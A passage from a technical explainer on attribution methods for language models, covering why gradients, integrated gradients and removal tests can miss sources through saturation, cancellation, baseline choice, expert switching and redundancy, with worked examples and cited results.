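Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on mathematical word problems with filler sentences inserted, using four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and five attribution methods. In one problem, row attribution missed two of the sentences needed for the answer, and CAGE credited all of them. Their coverage measure is the fraction of the original sentences whose credit is within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average. The gain depends on the attribution method. On Qwen 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.23 to 0.43 with a removal test but stayed at 0.58 with integrated gradients. Coverage is also higher when credit is evenly spread, which may not match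 how the model used the sentences. Deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring sentences first, are better evidence of faithfulness. CAGE did better than row attribution in all of them, by an average of 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on two other datasets.

However, CAGE cannot show a void, because it rescales the credit on the prompt to sum to 1 for each output token, even if the answer came mainly from the weights. Passing credit back to the prompt also doesn't remove an attention sink. If the 29% of credit on generated tokens in Nguyen's experiment were divided in the same proportions as the rest, template tokens would end up with about half of all the credit and the question with 35%.

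Pan and colleagues say that CAGE requires too much computation for long texts and works only on whole sentences. Their method, FlashTrace, scores a whole span of tokens in one pass, then traces from the reasoning back to the input in a second. On tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, it placed 51–76% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, compared with 17–23% for AttnLRP. But when the model had to look up eight separate keys, no method they tested exceeded 8%, so FlashTrace missed most of the relevant tokens even with the second pass.

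The same problem occurs in conversations where a model uses tools. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single pass of attribution gave the highest score to a cancellation confirmation that didn't mention insurance. The promise rested on an earlier message from the assistant, which had combined the customer's health reason with a field in the booking record. Tang and colleagues call this "provenance collapse". When they traced each intermediate message back in turn, the share of original sources they found rose from 18% to 87% on one of their two datasets.

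That result is better evidence of where the information appeared than of what the model used. Language models wrote the reference answers and GPT-4.1 generated the conversations, but the attributions came from smaller open models. A scorer that compared only the meaning of messages, without examining the internals of any model, also improved from 40% to 77% when it followed the chain.

Another approach is to explain the reasoning and the answer together. In the Geneva example, "Swiss" then becomes part of the output, and the influence of "Zurich" on it counts directly. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing chosen prompt tokens with a neutral marker and measuring how much the log-probability of the whole response changes when the response is held fixed. It divides this change into positive and negative scores that sum to it. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace found more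 of the relevant text than FlashTrace on all six retrieval tasks, by 6 to 24 percentage points, and did better on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test. It doesn't show how much of "Geneva" came from "Zurich", because the scores cover the whole response. But unlike CAGE, it can show a void, because the scores sum to nearly zero if replacing the prompt tokens barely changes the probability of the response.

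## Why can a gradient be zero for an input that matters?

Even when a researcher tests the right sources, a gradient method can give a source a score of zero although the output depends on it. One cause is saturation, where a small change to an input no longer changes the output but a large change would. The other is cancellation, where a component raises the output along one path through the model and lowers it by nearly the same amount along another.

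### A function that goes flat

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At the baseline $x = 0$, the output is $1 - 1 = 0$. As $x$ rises to 1, the output rises with a slope of 1. Above 1, $1 - x$ is negative, so ReLU returns zero, the output stays at 1, and the gradient is zero.

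Now let the actual input be $x = 2$. The slope there is 0, so saliency is 0 and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. But moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only input. Ablation to zero gives the correct score of 1. The completeness residual for gradient times input is also 1, so the method explains none of the change.

The gradient is correct as a slope, since moving $x$ from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 does not change the output. It is a mistake to read that slope as the contribution of $x$ relative to the baseline.

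Sundararajan and colleagues made this a requirement for attribution methods, called the sensitivity axiom. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Gradients violate the axiom, while integrated gradients satisfies it by including the slopes between 0 and 1. The axiom covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature, so a method can satisfy it and still give tokens too little credit when many change at once.

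### Saturated attention

The softmax in an attention head flattens in a similar way. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores $a_1$ and $a_2$. The weight on the first token and its slope are

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1 - a_2)}} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_1} = s(1 - s)$$

A weight of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of 6.9 between the scores. The slope is $0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.001. If a different word in the prompt lowered the first score by 10, the gradient would predict a loss of $10 \times 0.001 = 0.01$ in weight. The gap would actually become −3.1 and the weight would fall to 0.043, a loss of 0.956, which is almost 100 times the prediction. The head would then copy mostly from the other token.

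The scores come from queries and keys, so these receive the least credit in heads that put nearly all their weight on one token.

### Other places where a transformer saturates

The final softmax has the same problem. Suppose only two words are plausible and the model gives one of them a probability $p$ of 0.999. The gradient of that probability is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla(z_1 - z_2)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two logits. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, and it multiplies the gradient of every source. All the scores can therefore be close to zero because the model is confident. Taking the log-probability instead doesn't help much, because its factor is $1-p$, which is also 0.001. The logit difference has no such factor, so it is a better choice for confident answers.

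Normalisation also shrinks gradients. A transformer rescales the vector at each position to a standard size before passing it to attention or an MLP. In a simplified case, the model divides the vector (10, 1) by its length, 10.05, and outputs the first coordinate of the result, 0.995. Increasing the 10 also increases the length that divides it, so the slope is only about 0.001. Gradient times input gives the 10 a score of about 0.01, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 0.995.

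One remedy is to treat the length as a constant when computing the gradient. The slope becomes $1/10.05$ and the score $10/10.05 = 0.995$, which is correct here. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) included this step in its attribution method, and leaving it out made the explanations less faithful for most combinations of model and dataset. The remedy is still an approximation, because removing the first coordinate also raises the normalised second coordinate from 0.1 to 1, and a fixed length does not capture that effect.

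### Effects that cancel

A component can also get a score of zero without being in a flat region. An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, which affects the logit both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the effect through later layers is −9, for a total of +1. The gradient only approximates the second effect, because later layers are nonlinear. If it overestimates the size of that effect by about 11%, the estimate is −10, which cancels the direct effect and gives the head a score of zero.

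Taking absolute values doesn't help here, because the positive and negative parts cancel inside a single score. If the two paths cancel exactly in the model itself, a total effect of zero is correct, even though the head was active on both paths.

Edin and colleagues found another cancellation inside attention. Let $z$ be the logit and $g_k$ the rate at which it changes with the attention weight on token $k$. The gradient for the score of token $j$ is

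$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and carry the same information, $g_j$ and $g_k$ are equal and the gradient is zero, because raising one token's score only moves weight between tokens that contribute equally. But lowering both scores would change the output if a third token with different content then received the weight.

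They found this pattern in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on thresholds chosen for plotting, so the pattern is common, but its exact frequency is uncertain. Removing either token's score alone also changes nothing, so removal tests have the same problem.

### Attribution patching and AtP\*

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, described both saturation and cancellation as failures of attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

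$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial n}(x)$$

Here $n(x)$ is the component's activity on the actual prompt, and $n(x')$ is its activity on a second prompt, which supplies the replacement value. In one test, the actual prompt asked for the country Barcelona is in, and the second asked for the country Beijing is in.

Kramár and colleagues ran this test on Pythia-12B, an open model, and compared the ranking with the one from activation patching. Many queries and keys with large true effects ranked far too low. Patching many of these substantially changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation was the cause.

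The improved version, AtP\*, makes two corrections. For queries and keys, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the two-token example, it would use the actual drop in attention weight, 0.956, instead of the predicted 0.01. Correcting all queries and keys this way takes less computation than two forward passes.

GradDrop corrects for cancellation by running the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. In the earlier example, blocking the layer responsible for the −10 leaves +10, so the average is no longer zero.

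On the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement for attention came from recalculating the attention weights. GradDrop mainly helped with neurons, raising the ranks of the worst misses. Three of these had ratios of direct to total effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The two high ratios are consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so its low score must have another cause, perhaps two indirect paths cancelling each other. GradDrop was less useful for averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts.

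These results concern rankings. Kramár and colleagues didn't check how close the scores came to the true effect sizes, so a component could rise in the ranking and still get a score that is far too low.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the sizes. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error by the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that uses curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes:

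$$\text{corrected effect} = \nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the component's activity and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. A multi-step version divides the change into smaller steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one.

| Model | Task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
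|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The name task uses sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the answer is "Jessica". In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on this task but ranked 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

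The saturated softmax shows why several steps can be necessary. At a weight of 0.999, the curvature is almost as small as the slope. Lowering the score by 10 actually reduces the weight by 0.956, but the gradient alone predicts a reduction of 0.01 and a one-step correction predicts 0.06. With five steps the prediction is 0.99, because the later steps start where the function is steep. In the flat part of a ReLU, the slope and curvature are both exactly zero, so a one-step correction leaves the estimate at zero.

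For prompts about facts, the error was still at least about half the range of true effects in the two larger models, even with five steps. Zhang and Wang made these prompts by replacing one word with a random one, so the errors may be smaller for a more natural change.

They also found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, not from the curvature at the component itself. This is consistent with the correction in AtP\*, because they tested whole heads and MLP components, while that correction applies to queries and keys, which feed straight into a softmax.

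*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measures a few effects directly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. On a single prompt, many neurons have errors with the same sign, so the method adds the median error from a small sample to every unmeasured score. This reduced the average error in Gemma 2 9B by 17–26% compared with spending the same computing time on checking the highest scores. But the method adds the same amount to every unmeasured score, so it can't pick out an important neuron whose gradient is zero.

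A version for many prompts learns a separate correction for each component. It reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but increased the error by 52% on the name task in one of them. On the factual prompts, it measured only 13–18% of the attention heads, starting with those with the largest gradient scores, so a head whose gradient is always near zero would probably keep its low score.

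### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, apply second-order information to the tokens of a prompt. Their score for token $i$ combines three quantities:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ measures how much attention carries from the token to the output position, accounting for the size of the vectors copied. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the output's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5 in the experiments.

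In an exactly flat ReLU region, $S_i$ is zero along with the gradient, so only the masking term can contribute to the token's score. But HETA multiplies that term by the attention measure $M_i$, so a token with $M_i$ close to zero gets almost no credit even when masking it changes the answer. The score is also never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a token that supports the output from one that opposes it.

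Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods, including integrated gradients but not AttnLRP. Their main tests perturb the input according to the scores and measure how much the model's predictions change. In the test that targets high-scoring tokens, HETA got 10.3 for GPT-J on a set of long-range word associations, and the next-best method got 2.05. On two other datasets, HETA got 9.2 against 1.89, and 3.80 against 1.91. Removing any of the three quantities lowered the results.

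This is a large lead, but HETA has an advantage in these tests because its masking term already measures how the prediction changes when a token is missing. The results are also averages over all tokens, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from tokens that gradients miss because of saturation.

Another test joined a story passage to a science passage that answered a question. The score is the share of credit on the relevant science tokens minus the share on the story. The shares sum to 1 and HETA's scores are never negative, so the result can't exceed 1, but the published values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. The calculation must differ from the published definition, so these figures are hard to interpret.

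### What a near-zero gradient shows

A near-zero gradient means that a small change to one source, with the other inputs held fixed, would barely change the chosen output score. The source may still have contributed relative to a baseline, and a larger change could still have an effect. A near-zero gradient is also poor evidence that the model lacked the relevant information, since a confident answer can reduce the gradients for every source.

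Some causes of a zero gradient are easy to check. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 suggests that the head is saturated, and an output probability close to 1 is a reason to switch to the logit difference. A more direct test is to set the source to its baseline value and rerun the model. If the output changes, the source mattered and the void is an artefact of the method. Otherwise, the source may be irrelevant, or another component may have compensated for its removal.

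Testing every component in this way usually takes too much compute. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of low-scoring components to estimate an upper limit on the effect of any component the method missed. The estimate assumes the effects within a group roughly add up, so it is less reliable when components compensate for one another.

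## Does integrated gradients account for the whole output?

Integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem by averaging gradients at points between the baseline and the input. In theory, its scores sum exactly to the change in output between the two, but on language models the sum can be off by half of that change or more.

### Why the scores should sum to the change

Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input $i$ as

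$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline $x'$ to 1 at the actual input $x$. The integral is the average slope along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is how far the input moves.

To see why the scores add up, write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

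$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the slope on the left gives the total change in $g$. Therefore

$$\sum_i \phi_i = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness. The proof requires $f$ to be continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point. ReLU meets both conditions because its value never jumps and its slope is undefined only at zero.

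The same argument works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, so completeness determines the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because no other single path always gives equal scores to inputs that have the same values and play the same role.

### A residual from arithmetic alone

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the earlier function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so its score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the whole change in output.

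A computer can't evaluate the slope at every point, so the software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

With five steps, this takes the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.4, and the score is 0.8. The completeness residual is 0.2, or 20% of the change, and it comes entirely from approximating the integral with a finite sum. With 101 steps, the residual falls to about 1%.

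Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true change in output, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because the model was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) gives an upper limit on the error for smooth functions. The limit halves when the number of steps doubles and is higher when the gradient changes quickly along the path.

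### The output at the baseline

Even when the attributions sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, they don't account for $f(x')$, the model's output at the baseline, where it has no information from the prompt. No token gets credit for that part of the output, as with the bias in the earlier linear example.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the whole output. This works for a classifier's probability but is less useful for a logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a word's logit can be zero even when the model gives that word a high probability.

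A language model also makes a prediction at the baseline. If it already favours "the" there and the actual prompt leaves the logit of "the" almost unchanged, the scores will sum to nearly zero with no residual. The method has accounted for the change correctly, even though the result looks like a void. Reporting the baseline output $f(x')$ next to the scores helps readers recognise such cases.

### Choosing a baseline for text

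A black image is a natural blank for an image classifier. Text has no obvious equivalent, and researchers use several substitutes:

| Baseline | What replaces each word | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Matches no token |
| Padding | The token that fills up short inputs | Models usually learn to ignore it |
| Average | The mean of all token embeddings | Matches no token |
| [MASK] | The token that hides words during training | Exists only in models trained to fill in hidden words |

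Sundararajan and colleagues prefer an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They argue that training gives unimportant words small embeddings, so a vector of zeros represents a word with no importance, even though it isn't a valid input.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared all four on a model that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. The model is based on RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in hidden words. They tested faithfulness by measuring how much the rating changed when they removed the highest-scoring words, and then when they kept only those words.

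The [MASK] baseline had the smallest residual but did worst on both faithfulness tests. The padding and average baselines had the largest residuals, yet they were as faithful as the zero baseline. The differences in faithfulness were small but statistically significant for [MASK]. The zero baseline also produced the lowest output for most text lengths, and Aghababaei and colleagues used it for the rest of their work.

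The poor result for [MASK] may be due to RoBERTa's training, which masked only a small share of the words at a time. An input made almost entirely of masks would be unfamiliar to the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a baseline is valid only if the model has trained on inputs like it. Otherwise, the change in output partly reflects how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model trained to restore texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked, so for this model [MASK] does represent missing information. Most language models write from left to right and have no [MASK] token.

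No single baseline is always best for image models either. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compared twelve baselines and found that their effects depended on the model. For the image model EVA-02, a baseline that shuffles blocks of pixels did best on one of three measures and worst on the other two.

### Points on the path that match no text

Even with a good baseline, integrated gradients follows a path through inputs the model was not trained on. The point halfway between zero and the embedding of "Paris" is not the embedding of any token, and the method moves every word of the prompt through such points at once. A model trained with masks has still not been trained on half-masked words.

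Liu and colleagues compared integrated gradients, using a zero baseline and 20 steps, with gradient times input. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with padding and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. On story passages with Llama 3.2 3B, integrated gradients scored 0.77, gradient times input scored 1.32 and random tokens scored 0.34 (higher is better). On the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, the two gradient methods were almost equal. Averaging along the path therefore made the ranking worse on Llama and did not help on the others. Liu and colleagues think distortions near the start of the path contributed, especially attention sinks that appear when all the embeddings are close to zero.

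Normalisation before the first attention layer may add to this. It includes a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. In a simplified case, a coordinate that grows from 0 to 1 along the path becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \epsilon}}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, this value has already reached 0.98 at $\alpha = 0.05$, the first point of a 20-step sum, so nearly all the change happens before the method takes its first gradient. The sum captures only about 5% of the change, and even 1,000 steps would miss about 5%. In a real model, the size of this effect depends on $\epsilon$ and the size of the embeddings.

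However, integrated gradients did better in another comparison. *GrAInS* (2025) used attribution to choose the tokens from which to build steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Integrated gradients worked more reliably than either plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, both for language models and for models that also process images.

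One proposed remedy, discretized integrated gradients, moves each point on the path to the embedding of a real token. According to Aghababaei and colleagues, this requires a computationally heavy search and had brought no consistent improvement on a RoBERTa model. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes a further problem in genetics, where each value on such a path is valid but the combination may never occur. The same problem can arise in text, since a sequence of real words can be nonsense.

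Another variant, sequential integrated gradients, varies one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It does not satisfy completeness. In tests by Aghababaei and colleagues, it took ten times as long and improved only one of the two faithfulness measures, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens.

### Letting the prediction define the baseline

Some newer methods look for an input at which the model's prediction itself contains little information. Choi and colleagues slightly adjust the model's weights to make it worse at classifying a given image. They then search for a small change to the image that makes the original model give the same weakened prediction, and use the changed image as the baseline.

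On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, they added the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image first and measured how quickly the model's confidence rose. Their method scored 0.71, compared with 0.32 for ordinary integrated gradients. Confidence also rose more steadily along the path with their method, which had a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for ordinary integrated gradients.

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) instead start at the actual image and change it step by step until the model gives every class about the same probability. They first choose the intermediate predictions, along the shortest path from the original prediction to the final one. (The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length 1, so this path is an arc on a sphere.) They then look for images that produce those predictions and add up the gradients along the way.

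Across six image models, the method improved most clearly on a test of whether the sizes of the scores match their effects. In tests that remove or restore pixels, it was competitive but not clearly better. Completeness holds only relative to the image at which the search stops, and the model's prediction for that image may not be even.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to text. Assigning equal probability to 1,000 image classes is a reasonable way to represent no information. But assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would be very unusual for a language model, which normally assigns common words higher probability than rare ones even with almost no context.

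### Experts that switch along the path

In a mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE, a router scores the expert sub-networks for each token, and the model runs only the highest-scoring few. The choice of experts can change suddenly along the path, which breaks the continuity that completeness requires.

A small example shows why a switch carries no gradient. Let

$$f(x) = x_1 + 3\,s(x_2)$$

where $s$ is 0 if $x_2$ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 4. The slope for $x_1$ is always 1, so it gets a score of 1. The slope for $x_2$ is zero on both sides of the switch, and the jump takes place at a single point with no width, so $x_2$ gets a score of 0. The residual is 3, or 75% of the change, and no number of steps can reduce it.

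In a real model, two experts have equal router scores at the moment one replaces the other. Their outputs usually differ, so the model's output can still jump.

Nguyen measured how much this matters in OLMoE-1B-7B on 60 questions. In one version, the router selected experts again at every step. In the other, it kept the experts selected for the actual input, and only the weights for combining their outputs could change. The residual is the total missing change across all output tokens divided by the total change.

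| Model | Discrete choices along the path | Residual at each number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Recomputed | 56% (20), 121% (50), 47% (200) |
| OLMoE | Frozen | 37% (50), 17% (200) |
| Steerling-8B Base | Fixed when the text was generated | 47% (32), 26% (128), 18% (256) |
| Steerling-8B Instruct | Fixed when the text was generated | 74% (32), 27% (128), 13% (2,048) |

The OLMoE figures are medians. A residual above 100% means that the error is larger than the change. Freezing the choice of experts lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200 steps. In smaller trials on two other models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, recomputing the choice also gave large, erratic residuals. Freezing the choice changed these residuals substantially, but they did not settle at a low value.

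Nguyen ran the same code on a linear model, where it was accurate to within 0.001%, which is good evidence that the code is correct. But the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the check can't show whether 200 steps are enough for OLMoE. The 17% that remained after freezing may come from using too few steps or from running the model at low numerical precision.

Steerling-8B offers a comparison in which no discrete choice could change along the path. The model fills in masked positions over several rounds, and Nguyen replayed the order it had used when it generated the text. Adding steps generally reduced the residual, though not every time. This is consistent with switching being the cause in OLMoE, but the two models also differ in size, design and training data. The experiment with frozen experts is stronger evidence because it removes the switching and changes nothing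 else.

Freezing can eliminate the residual and still leave an input without the credit it should get. In the example above, holding the switch in its final position turns the function into $x_1 + 3$. The output at the baseline is now 3 instead of 0, so the change is 1, and the scores sum to it exactly. But $x_2$ still has a score of 0, although it was responsible for three quarters of the original change. Freezing the choice of experts in a real model similarly removes any credit a token should get for determining which experts run.

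### Does a large residual make the scores useless?

Nguyen also tested whether OLMoE's scores ranked tokens correctly, recomputing the choice of experts. Removing tokens by score lowered the output faster than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens. Restoring tokens by score beat random order for 78%. The rank correlation between the residual and the size of this advantage was only −0.26 for removal and −0.22 for restoration. Larger residuals therefore went with slightly worse rankings, but the residual poorly predicted the quality of any given ranking.

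Aghababaei and colleagues found similar results. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 300 reduced the residual but barely changed the faithfulness curves. This makes sense if every token is missing about the same proportion of its credit. Scores of 8, 4 and 2 rank the tokens in the same order as scores of 4, 2 and 1, even though the second set accounts for only half as much of the output.

The residual matters more when someone reads the scores as amounts, as in the claim that the question contributed a quarter of the output. It also matters when the missing credit belongs to one source. In the switch example, $x_2$ has the largest effect but ranks last. A good average over many tokens can hide such cases, so a large residual is still a reason to test the low-scoring tokens directly.

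### What a zero score can mean

A residual of zero doesn't make low scores safe to interpret either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a common use of attribution, which is to predict how the output would respond if one feature changed by a limited amount. Their theorem has three premises:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify.
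- The feature can take any value in a range around its actual value, and the baseline is at least partly outside that range.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take any two behaviours, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. Suppose someone tries to tell them apart using only the attribution scores. Let sensitivity be the lowest rate at which the test recognises one behaviour, across all models that show it, and specificity the lowest rate for the other. The theorem states that

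$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no test based on the scores can do better than guessing.

This is because completeness ties the scores to the output at the baseline, which may be far from the actual input. With a single feature, the score is simply $f(x) - f(x')$. For example, $2x - x^2$ and a function that is always zero both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and at an actual input of 2, so both get a score of 0. But lowering the input from 2 to 1 raises the first function to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Conversely, the ReLU function from earlier gets a score of 1 at $x = 2$, where small changes to the input have no effect.

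With several features, a feature can score zero even if returning it to its baseline would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is always smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values attribute one half to each feature. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective.

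People do read zero scores as evidence of no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the relative risk of death. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They asked whether the scores showed which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because both questions concern small changes.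 No method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments did not include language models.

Nguyen notes that integrated gradients is not complete on a mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. This is not evidence that the scores are more reliable there. In the switch example, the method is incomplete because it misses the effect of $x_2$.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. For example, one might ask whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. They calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the features do, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is impractical to test every combination of tokens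 in a long prompt.

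## Why can removing a real source change nothing?

Removing a source can leave the output unchanged even when that source played a part. Another source may have been enough to produce the same output, in which case removing either one alone changes nothing.

### Two inputs when one is enough

Take the function

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\, a + b)$$

with $a = b = 1$ and a baseline of zero. The output is 1. Setting $a$ to zero gives $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and setting $b$ to zero gives the same, so a removal test scores both inputs at zero. Yet the output falls to 0 when both are gone. The gradient is zero as well, because the sum is 2 and a small change leaves it above 1. With a single saturated input, ablation gave the right answer where the gradient failed. Here both fail, and the completeness residual is the entire change of 1.

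Shapley values avoid the problem by also testing each input without the other. Adding $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1 when $b$ is absent and leaves it at 1 when $b$ is present, so $a$ gets the average increase of 0.5, as does $b$. Integrated gradients also gives each input 0.5, since the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second.

Edin and colleagues borrow an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have been fatal. Preventing one soldier from firing doesn't save the prisoner, so considering the soldiers one at a time would lead to the conclusion that neither caused the death.

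Removing all the sources and then restoring them one at a time takes fewer tests than trying every combination. In the example, restoring $a$ alone raises the output from 0 to 1. This still works with three or more redundant sources, where even removing them in pairs would not change the output. But restoring sources one at a time misses those that only have an effect together. If the function is $\min(a, b)$, restoring one input leaves the output at 0, while removing one lowers it from 1 to 0.

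In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore combine the two tests. They classify a connection inside the model as part of an "OR gate" if only restoration detects it, and as part of an "AND gate" if only removal does. If both tests detect it, it adds its own share to the output. When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name, removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed its predictions, but removing two that fed the same component did. The connections in an OR gate nearly always came from components with the same function, as expected if they were duplicates. The two tests cannot identify every interaction. Chen and colleagues give the example of "exclusive or", where the output is on only when exactly one of the two inputs is on.

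### Two tokens with the same content

Attention can easily produce this kind of redundancy. Suppose a head reads three tokens. The first two carry the same information, which we write as a value of 1, and the third is empty, with a value of 0. Their attention scores are 5, 5 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the head outputs 0.997.

If we mask the first token, softmax moves almost all of its weight to the second:

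$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^0} = \frac{148.4}{149.4} = 0.993$$

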